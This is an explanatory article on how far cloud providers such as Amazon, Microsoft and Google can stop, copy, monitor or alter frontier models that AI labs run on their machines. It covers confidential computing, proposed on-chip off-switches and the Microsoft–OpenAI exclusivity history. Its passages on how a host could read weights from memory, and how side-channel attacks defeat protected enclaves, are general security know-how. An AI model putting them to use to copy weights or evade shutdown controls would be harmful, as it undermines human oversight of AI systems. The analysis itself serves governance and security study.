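# How much control do cloud providers have over frontier AI models?

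## What does a cloud provider do for an AI lab?

A cloud provider owns large numbers of computers and rents out their use over a network. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Their customers include the AI labs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both labs build frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, and train and run them mostly on other companies' computers. A lab's host is a company whose computers the lab uses to train or run its models.

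Cloud providers and AI labs usually have ties beyond hosting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested in Anthropic, buy its models for their own use, and sell AI products that compete with it. Anthropic called these relationships "multifaceted and complex" in the prospectus for its share sale, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A provider in that position might be able to stop or slow down a model it did not build, or set terms for its release. Its actual power to do so depends on engineering, contracts, law and money.

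### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively small amount of software that does arithmetic with them. To train the model, the lab starts with random weights, feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a vast number of times on thousands of linked chips, then trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. The result is a set of files that can be copied, and anyone with a usable copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

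Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. A user's question goes to a data centre, where software turns it into numbers, passes them through the weights and produces the answer piece by piece. The weights have to be in the chips' memory during inference, so a lab that serves its model from rented machines has put a working copy on another company's hardware. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as the model has users. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns and uses the world's AI chips.

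### Why labs rent

The main reason is the amount of computing capacity labs need. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw; one gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, as Quartz (2026) noted.) Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and the rest to buildings, land, cooling and electrical equipment. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, so at that rate one gigawatt would cost nearly a year's revenue.

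*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation in general terms. Ownership is concentrated because the upfront cost is large and a company that builds many data centres builds each more cheaply. According to Epoch AI's figures, which do not capture every chip, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The only frontier developer listed in its own right among the main owners in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) was xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX.

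### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the lab rents machines and runs its own service on them. The host supplies chips, power, cooling and a network connection, while the lab installs its model, manages customer accounts and bills its customers. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic took over the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. People who use Claude on those chips don't deal with SpaceX and can't tell that it is involved.

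AI labs can also rent computing capacity from companies other than the hyperscalers. TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, is to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). Labs have also begun to lease data centre sites. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has leased a campus of that size from SB Energy, a company of the Japanese investor SoftBank. Anthropic has a similar programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases computing capacity from them. Forlini describes it as a way to depend less on competitors. Anthropic still relies on other companies to run the sites, but those companies do not sell a rival to Claude.

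A cloud company can also sell the model itself through a model platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry. Amazon sells Claude to business customers through Bedrock (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). A bank that buys Claude this way has its account with Amazon, sends its requests to an Amazon service and pays Amazon. This puts the cloud company between the lab and the user, which is not the case when it only rents out machines. It could drop the model from its catalogue, or close one customer's account, while the lab's own website carried on as before. Heim and colleagues also separate the two businesses, as their proposals for regulating "compute providers" cover companies that rent out flexible computing power but not services that offer a ready-made model.

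OpenAI's models became available on Google Cloud in October 2026, which put them on all three major American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). OpenAI also lists its products in the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Oracle. A marketplace listing ties a lab to a cloud provider less closely than a place on the provider's model platform, because a listing is mainly a way to take orders. In *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026), an OpenAI executive says the marketplaces are attractive because many large customers have already committed big budgets to a cloud provider.

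A cloud provider can also hold a licence to a lab's models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Under the terms OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights covering model weights and the code for inference and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), which is essentially everything needed to run and modify a model. The two companies amended the deal in April 2026, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. If a provider without a licence fell out with a lab, it could turn off the machines but would be left with idle chips. Microsoft's licence gives it the right to keep using OpenAI's models in its own products.

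At Google, finally, the lab and the host are one company. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models and runs them on Google's machines, many of which use Google-designed chips called TPUs. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, but DeepMind does not get all of it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Google rents a large part to other firms and uses more for its other products. Outsiders can only guess at DeepMind's share, which Epoch AI estimates as the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. If Google's data centre staff and its lab disagree about a model, Google's management settles it, since there is no contract between separate companies. Heim and colleagues argue that any duties placed on hosts should also cover these in-house cases, because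 a company could otherwise escape them by classing its computing as internal.

In practice, cloud providers combine these roles. Amazon rents machines to Anthropic and also sells Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft rents machines to OpenAI, resells its models and holds a license to its technology.

### Who hosts whom in December 2026

OpenAI has quickly added cloud providers. Microsoft remains its primary provider, and new OpenAI products still go first to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to CIO Dive (2026). According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use Google's cloud as well, and in February 2026 it announced plans to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, while Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips at a site under construction for OpenAI in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the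 site will hold about 5.1 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028, roughly three times what OpenAI had across all its data centres at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's main compute suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), it also has smaller deals with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and it owes much of the money under these contracts whether or not it uses the capacity.

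| Lab | Main owners of the machines | Other ties between lab and host | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | Microsoft is a major shareholder and licensee; Amazon has announced a $50 billion investment | Epoch AI; Directions on Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors, customers and competitors; SpaceX is a competitor | Forlini; Kahn |
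| Google DeepMind | Google | Same company; Google also rents capacity from SpaceX | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | Same company; SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google | Epoch AI; Ji |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Same company | Epoch AI |

The question of how much power a cloud provider has over another company's model therefore arises mainly for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also two of the biggest users of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates are that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Anthropic about 1.2 million, and SpaceX's lab about 600,000.

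### Four kinds of control

People can mean different things when they say a cloud company "controls" a model. One meaning is technical control, which is what the owner of the machines can do to them without anyone's permission: cut the power, block the network, delete files or perhaps read what is in memory. The owner has this control even where using it would breach a contract.

Contractual control comes from the agreements a cloud provider and a lab sign. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are an unusually clear example. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of Anthropic's amended filing, reports that either side can end them on 90 days' notice, which can be given no earlier than January 2027. A contract can also give a provider control through exclusivity, a promise that only one cloud company may host or sell a lab's models.

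Legal control covers the duties that the law places on a host and the orders that a government may give it. Some of these duties are old and unrelated to frontier AI. Heim and colleagues mention laws that require hosts to report child sexual abuse material, as well as data protection rules that limit what hosts may do with customers' information. These rules can stop a host from looking at that information.

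Financial control is influence through money, whether as a shareholder, a lender or a supplier who sets the price. The size of a stake can overstate this influence. In the spring of 2026 Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at about $74 billion, but the holding was made up of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and non-voting preferred stock, as Nolan reported. Google held around 14%, with a contractual limit of 15%. Holdings like these give the host a financial interest in the lab's success without giving it control of the lab. A supplier's power to set prices and decide which customers get capacity first may matter more. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its hosts could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity runs short.

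### Five questions about practical control

The control that matters for a model's deployment is practical control, which is the actual ability to stop, limit or change it. A host may have a formal right that it could never use, or an ability that no document mentions. Five questions help establish whether a host has practical control in a given case.

1. Does the host know of the problem? Hosts see bills and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognise a large training run, but not to tell whether a lab has carried out a particular safety test.

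2. Can it act? The same authors list what a host might do, from restricting a customer's access to refusing to deploy a model or disabling a system that is misbehaving. Precision is the difficulty. Switching off a hall of servers stops every user of the model there, including the thousands who were doing no harm.

3. May it act? The contract might allow suspension only on stated grounds or after a period of notice, and the law might require action or forbid it. A host that acts without the right to do so can still halt a service tonight and lose the lawsuit two years later.

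4. Would it act? Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026 alone, a reason to be slow to damage the lab. A host that sells a competing model has the opposite temptation, and might act when there is no safety problem at all.

5. Could the lab carry on elsewhere? Anthropic has spent years on software that moves its work between four makes of chip at several cloud companies, as Forlini reported. That helps only if another host has room.

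A host can stop a dangerous model if it knows of the problem, is able and willing to act, and the lab has nowhere else to go. It needs permission to do so lawfully, and may well hold back if it expects to be sued. A host that only wants better terms from a lab can threaten to withdraw its machines without finding anything wrong with the model. Whether the lab has somewhere else to go can also change from month to month. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX could end its supply to Anthropic in the spring of 2027, before much of the replacement capacity has arrived. If SpaceX gave the same notice two years later, it might do Anthropic very little harm.

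## What can a host see, copy and switch off?

A host might want to do three things to a lab's model. It might stop the model by taking away something the model needs in order to run. It might read or copy the weights, which would give the host a working model of its own. Or it might change how the model behaves, for example by filtering the answers or serving an older version. Users notice a stopped model within minutes, and the host can start it again. Copying can happen in secret, and even if the lab finds out, it can't be sure of getting every copy back.

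Encryption can keep a host from reading a model, and related checks can expose attempts to tamper with it, but the host can still turn the model off.

### From the power supply up

Electricity, cooling and the network connection are the bottom layer. Cutting the power stops everything in the building, but an engineer can use the network to block one group of machines and leave the rest running. The usage data a host collects at this level doesn't show a model's weights or the content of requests.

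A technician who can touch the machines can also swap parts or take out a drive. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes staff specify which part of a data centre they need to enter, limits how long they have access, and wipes or destroys storage media before the media leave the site. A stolen drive is little use if it holds only encrypted files and the key is somewhere else. The weights in a running chip's memory are more exposed, because they must be decrypted before the chip can do arithmetic on them.

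A program called a hypervisor runs on a server's hardware and divides the server among customers, giving each one a "virtual machine" that behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor allocates memory to each virtual machine, so whoever controls the hypervisor can usually read that memory. AWS notes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. On such a system, an administrator could in principle copy a model's weights while the model was running.

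AWS has tried to remove this possibility with its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its modern rented machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three parts: separate cards that handle storage and networking, a stripped-down hypervisor that nobody can log in to, and a security chip that guards against unauthorised changes to the firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, no person or system at the company can read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS admits that, as a result, its engineers cannot debug some rare faults in place and have to reproduce them with the customer's help.

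Most of the evidence for these claims comes from AWS. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and, by Wilson's account, affirmed all of the claims. In 2026 AWS added a component that keeps customers on the same server apart, backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* presents this as formal verification of the hypervisor. The proof rules out leaks between virtual machines, but AWS could still install different software one day, because it writes the software and decides which updates are authorised. Nitro therefore protects a lab well against a curious or bribed employee, and less certainly against a decision by Amazon as a company. Such a decision could also breach a contract, because Amazon's service terms restrict access by its staff.

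Hosts normally stop a customer at the layer of accounts and permissions. A lab uses its account to sign in, rent machines and pay, so a host can shut out that lab by suspending the account, without affecting other customers or knowing what is in the machines' memory. Reading a customer's data is harder at this layer. AWS says it has no "super-user key" that would let one of its services into a customer's resources in another service without the customer's authorisation.

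Encryption keys work in a similar way. AWS runs a service that stores customers' keys, and it says that its staff have no technical means of getting at customer data there. Customers can also set up encryption so that AWS cannot use a key without their direct authorisation. But the key service runs on Amazon's machines. A lab that kept its only key there and lost its account couldn't open its encrypted files, so encryption can give the host another way to stop a model. A lab can guard against this by keeping copies of the key and the weights with someone else.

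The top layer is the serving software, which loads the weights, takes in requests and sends back answers. Google Cloud describes inference as the stage where prompts, answers and intermediate results flow through this software. Whoever operates the software can therefore inspect or alter that data, unless the design prevents it. The lab operates the serving software when it rents machines, but the cloud company usually does so on a model platform.

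### How confidential computing works

Encryption protects files on a drive and messages on a network, but a processor normally needs data in readable form while it works on them. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to close that gap. A lab that wanted to hide its weights from its host would go through roughly these steps:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted files to the host. It keeps the key.
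2. The host's machine sets up a protected area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. The hardware blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading what is inside.
3. As software loads, the machine computes a short fingerprint of it. Changing a single character of the software would produce a different fingerprint.
4. The hardware puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed proof of what is running is called attestation.
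5. The lab checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open.
6. The software in the protected area decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

If the host has altered the software, the fingerprints don't match, so the lab withholds the key and the host can't read the files. The same check protects a model against secret changes as well as copying. Wilson says that customers using Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated areas inside an AWS virtual machine, likewise verify that only authorised code is running before they release anything sensitive.

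Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is free of flaws. If the lab's own program has a bug that leaks the weights, the report will still be valid. The lab also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could forge reports if it kept a copy of the signing key.

### What the chips protect

The protection differs from one make of chip to another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant current example because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, the chip verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, and a protected area on the server's main processor checks the chip's attestation reports. The main weakness Ansari found was that Nvidia's protection did not extend to work spread over several chips, which frontier models require. This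 finding rests on earlier research, which also reported that Nvidia planned to add this support in its next generation. Nvidia has since marketed its Blackwell chips as protecting the links between chips, so the gap may be smaller now.

Amazon's Trainium chip relies on the Nitro machine around it for protection. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), AWS said that no employee can reach the data customers send to an AI chip in a Nitro machine. It named Trainium, its other chip Inferentia and several kinds of Nvidia machine. Since 2025, customers have also been able to use attestation to check which software their virtual machine is running.

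Google's TPUs are harder to assess. Ansari compares designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia but not Google's. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on TPUs inside protected environments, but that system serves features in Google's own products, and a lab that rents TPUs needs the same assurance for its own software. Amazon designs its Trainium chips and the machines that hold them, and Google does the same with TPUs. When a host uses Nvidia chips, a second company vouches for part of the hardware, but a lab using Trainium or TPUs has to rely on the host's claims about its own equipment and whatever outside reviewers have confirmed.

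Researchers have broken protected areas before. Ansari recounts a series of flaws in Intel's SGX, an early design for ordinary processors. In some attacks, the attacker infers the protected data from how much power the chip draws or how long each operation takes. Designers of these systems generally don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters here because the host has the machine in its own building. Ansari is somewhat reassured that probing chips one by one is too slow to defeat controls on thousands of them. But to steal a model's weights, a thief needs to break only one chip, or a handful if the model is spread across several.

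The labs have published little about how far they use confidential computing. In 2024 OpenAI asked the industry for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were loaded, but it was not describing its own service. Anthropic's guides to Claude on Microsoft's and Google's platforms explain who operates each service but don't mention confidential computing.

The host could still switch the model off even if this kind of protection were perfect. A protected area needs electricity, and attestation needs a network connection so that the lab can receive the report and send the key. A host can therefore stop the model without seeing inside it by blocking that connection while a machine restarts. Ansari rates denying a customer access to cloud computing as possible today, whereas attestation on AI chips that is good enough for regulators still needs research and development.

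### Who can reach prompts and weights on a platform

On a model platform, the host's control depends on whether the host or the lab runs the serving software. A lab can sell a service through a cloud company's catalogue and still run it itself, so there are three arrangements to compare.

| What the host might do | Lab rents machines | Host runs the model platform | Lab runs a service sold through the host |
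|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Suspend the account or cut off the machines | Remove the model for everyone, or refuse one customer | Refuse sign-ins and sales; cut off the machines if it owns them |
| Read or copy the weights | Depends on how well the machines shut out the host's staff | The host's own software loads the weights, so its internal rules matter most | Same as for rented machines, if the host owns them |
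| Change the behaviour | Would have to tamper with the lab's software | Can add filters, set limits and choose retirement dates | Would have to tamper with the lab's software |

Amazon's Bedrock is a clear example of a platform that the host runs. AWS keeps each lab's models in a dedicated account that the lab cannot enter, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic likewise tells customers in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that its personnel have no access to the infrastructure that runs Claude there. Anthropic also depends on AWS to withdraw a model. In June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke all users' access to two Claude models, as InfoQ (2026) reported.

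Amazon's employees are not supposed to have access either. Bedrock runs on an engine called Mantle, and AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that no operator can sign in to it and that it runs only signed software. The parts that handle weights also produce attestation reports. This design protects well against an individual employee, but less well against Amazon itself, because AWS approves the software that Mantle accepts. To get the full protection of confidential computing against Amazon, a lab would need to approve that software itself and withhold the key to its weights until it had checked the attestation report.

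Prompts get different treatment from weights. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and that its staff may review them. AWS does this because Anthropic, which makes the models, requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS does not pass the material on to Anthropic. Customers who refuse these terms cannot use the models unless they qualify for an exemption. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its automatic classifiers flag. For Claude Opus 4.8, it keeps nothing. AWS describes Bedrock's design as "zero operator access", but some of the most capable models on the platform are an exception because a lab wanted closer monitoring.

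AWS also sells access to Claude through a second service, which Anthropic runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in, permissions and billing, while Anthropic operates the model and processes the prompts. AWS could lock a customer out of this service as easily as out of Bedrock, but it ordinarily has no role in what Claude answers.

Google offers the same choice. In the Google-managed version, Google runs Claude, sets usage quotas and decides when each model retires, and its retirement dates can differ from Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. On the former Vertex AI, now part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for models it designates "Advanced AI". These include all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol. Google keeps the logs for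 up to 30 days, and authorised employees may read prompts that its classifiers flag. A customer's own encryption keys do not cover these logs. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic, which Bedrock's customers do not have to do. Google's published rules for this monitoring cover prompts and responses, but not which of its staff can access the weights.

What Microsoft can see, copy and switch off depends on which lab made the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in Foundry on its own machines, without any connection to OpenAI's services, and states that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts. Microsoft employees can read flagged prompts after a manager approves the request. Microsoft's licence already gives it rights to OpenAI's weights, so the weights are less of a secret between the two companies than between other labs and their hosts.

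Anthropic operates Claude even when customers buy it through Microsoft Foundry, although Microsoft has described its AI platform as hosted entirely on its own servers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists some models as available on Azure machines and all of them as available on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Fable and Mythos are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft could remove them from its catalogue or block customers from signing in, but Anthropic controls the computers that answer the requests.

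### Changing a model without touching its weights

A host that runs the serving software can change what users receive without changing the model's weights. Microsoft checks the prompts and answers of OpenAI's models in real time and filters harmful content according to set thresholds. AWS may block a request if its systems detect apparent child sexual abuse material in an image. A host could use the same filtering systems to stop a model from answering questions on dangerous subjects.

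A host can also easily change a model's speed and availability. It can lower a customer's quota until a service built on the model becomes too slow to use. It can also be late with updates. Anthropic notes that Claude's features reach Bedrock on Amazon's release schedule, while they typically reach the Anthropic-run service on AWS the same day as Anthropic's own service.

Altering the weights would be a much bigger step. A host could fine-tune a model to be more or less cautious, but it would need readable weights, the software and skill to retrain them, and a way to deploy the new version without the lab noticing. Microsoft has the licence and the means to adapt OpenAI's models openly. Tampering by a host that only rents out machines would be sabotage, and a lab that checked attestation reports would have a good chance of catching it.

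### Limits built into the chips

Some researchers want to build limits into the chip so that someone other than the machine's owner could slow or stop it. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI computing, and rated each on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Built-in off-switches and remote disablement still needed research and development, unlike cutting off cloud access, and Ansari rated the politics of remote disablement as speculative.

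The most detailed off-switch design would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block would control an essential circuit and hold an allowance that ran down as the chip worked. A licensing authority would top up the allowance with a signed message. If the allowance ran out, the block would halt its circuit and the chip would start to malfunction. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against an attacker who manipulates the voltage or measures the chip's power use.

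A milder proposal would cut a chip's performance to 1% of its normal level when its licence expired. Intel already does something similar commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Chips could also check their own location by timing how long signals take to reach trusted servers, and stop working if they couldn't verify it. Ansari rates the software version of this location check as feasible in the near term.

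None of this will affect hosts soon. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had made working chips to either of the two leading designs for on-chip control. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread. Most proposals also concern training. Ansari found almost no work on using hardware to control inference, which is what matters once a model is in use.

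Such switches would also take some control away from hosts, because whoever issued the licences, most likely a government or group of governments, could stop machines that a host wanted to keep running. Ansari expects many countries to reject the switches if one state controls them. They would add little control over a lab that rents its computers, because the host can already suspend the lab's account. They would matter most for companies such as Meta and SpaceX that run models on their own machines, because no outside host can suspend them.

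## What did exclusivity give Microsoft over OpenAI?

From July 2019 to January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and for fifteen months after that it kept the sole right to host OpenAI's main product for software developers. Exclusivity let Microsoft block other companies from hosting or selling OpenAI's models. The terms the two companies announced did not give Microsoft the right to stop a model because it was dangerous.

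Microsoft and OpenAI have described their contracts in a series of short public statements. Further details came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies went to trial. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, argued that it had abandoned its mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft.

### What Microsoft could block

Much of the bargaining was over OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model and get answers back.

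| Period | Where OpenAI could get computing capacity | Where customers could get its models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2025 | Microsoft only, unless it agreed otherwise | From OpenAI or Microsoft, with the API on Azure only |
| January to October 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | No change |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Any supplier, but the API had to run on Azure | API on Azure only, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud |
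| Since 27 April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, though new products go to Azure first |

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI as part of their first agreement. OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling its technology. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its rights grew with each deal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to build products from OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell that technology itself. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected how the technology was commercialised.

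The arrangement also constrained Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had less computing power than they needed. He described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. If Microsoft had withdrawn its machines in 2023, it would have harmed the supplier of the models in its own products.

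Microsoft gave up its hold on training first. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with Oracle and SoftBank to build up to $500 billion of data centres. On the same day, Microsoft said that a right of first refusal had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before anyone else. Microsoft could now keep OpenAI from getting new capacity elsewhere only by supplying it itself. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". It kept its exclusivity over the API, which brought paying customers to Azure.

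The right of first refusal lasted nine months. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed Microsoft's support to do it smoothly. According to Microsoft's statement that month, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now ran to 2032 instead of 2030.

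Two of the new permissions in that deal suggest how far Microsoft's veto had reached. OpenAI could now offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud, and it could release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want a say in such releases, because publishing weights ends any exclusive right to host them. A say could also have helped Microsoft prevent unlimited copying of a dangerous model, but the statement gives no reason for the criteria.

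### The dispute over "stateless" calls

In February 2026, while Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents, and that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS. The two companies also planned a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents on Bedrock.

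The distinction between stateless and stateful services had a legal use, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, because Microsoft's exclusive right covered stateless APIs but not a runtime environment. A stateless service keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software has to resend the whole conversation each time if the model is to remember it. A stateful service stores the history itself, along with files, results from other programs and a record of the agent's remaining tasks. For example, an insurer's agent might read a claim on Monday, wait two days for a manager's approval and then arrange the payment. OpenAI argued that stateless APIs were not enough for work like this, according to the same source.

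The line is hard to draw because a stateful agent still has to call a model. Each time the insurer's agent chooses its next step, the environment sends the stored history to the model in a request that can look just like an ordinary stateless call. If such requests counted as stateless, Amazon would be selling an agent service whose model ran on Microsoft's computers. If they counted as part of the environment, OpenAI could move much of its business to Amazon by selling agents instead of plain access to models.

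Microsoft and OpenAI publicly took the first view. In a joint statement in February 2026, they said that any stateless calls arising from a partnership with a third party, "including Amazon", would run on Azure. Frontier would also stay on Azure, even though Amazon was to distribute it. The companies said nothing had changed since October, but the October terms referred to "API products", without the word "stateless". Either the contract had always contained the narrower term, or the companies had settled on a reading that allowed the Amazon partnership.

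Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), a commentary from an advisory firm that follows Microsoft. Microsoft had some reason to hold back, since its share of OpenAI's revenue included money from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds.

The argument became moot on 27 April 2026. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products on any cloud, and Amazon's chief executive said OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft kept only the right to offer the products first, and the companies announced no minimum length for that head start.

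### Blocking a sale and stopping a model

Suppose OpenAI had released a model in 2024 that turned out to give useful help with biological weapons. The exclusivity terms would have let Microsoft object to Google Cloud selling the model, but not to OpenAI offering it to the public through ChatGPT. Microsoft could have removed the model from its own products and platform. To stop everyone else from using it, Microsoft would have had to cut off the machines OpenAI used, and its right to do that would have depended on other parts of the contract.

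Exclusivity would still have made a cut-off far more effective. A lab with one host has no other machines ready to take over, so Microsoft could probably have halted OpenAI's whole service in 2024, lawfully or not. OpenAI now also uses several other hosts. Microsoft could still do great damage by withdrawing capacity, but OpenAI could keep part of its service running elsewhere and choose which customers to serve first.

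Because the licence also gave Microsoft the models, OpenAI could not have completely withdrawn a dangerous one unless Microsoft stopped using it too. In 2023, Lokmat Times carried a Wall Street Journal report that a few select teams at Microsoft had access to model weights, but most did not.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review dangerous models. Microsoft described it in October 2023 in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a further product. Their staff then documented for the board the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, with adversarial tests where appropriate. The board's processes dated from 2021, and it reviewed models including GPT-4, OpenAI's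 leading model in 2023. Microsoft separately reviewed each finished product.

A joint board can hold back a model only if both companies wait for its decision, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, said that Microsoft had not. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he said that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He was told that the board had not approved the test. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

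Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this in June 2024. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Shaw's mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own paper, which dates the board's processes to 2021. An earlier Microsoft statement, quoted by Semafor, said that a chat feature "based on earlier models" had been tested in India since late 2020, but that leaves open what Microsoft added to it in 2022.

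Other reporting from the time also describes OpenAI as the more cautious partner. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, says that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot into Bing on the unreleased GPT-4, and that Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft had a licence, a product to launch and a rival in Google, and this evidence suggests that it was the company that most needed a check. OpenAI's record is also open to question. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer alleged at the trial that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

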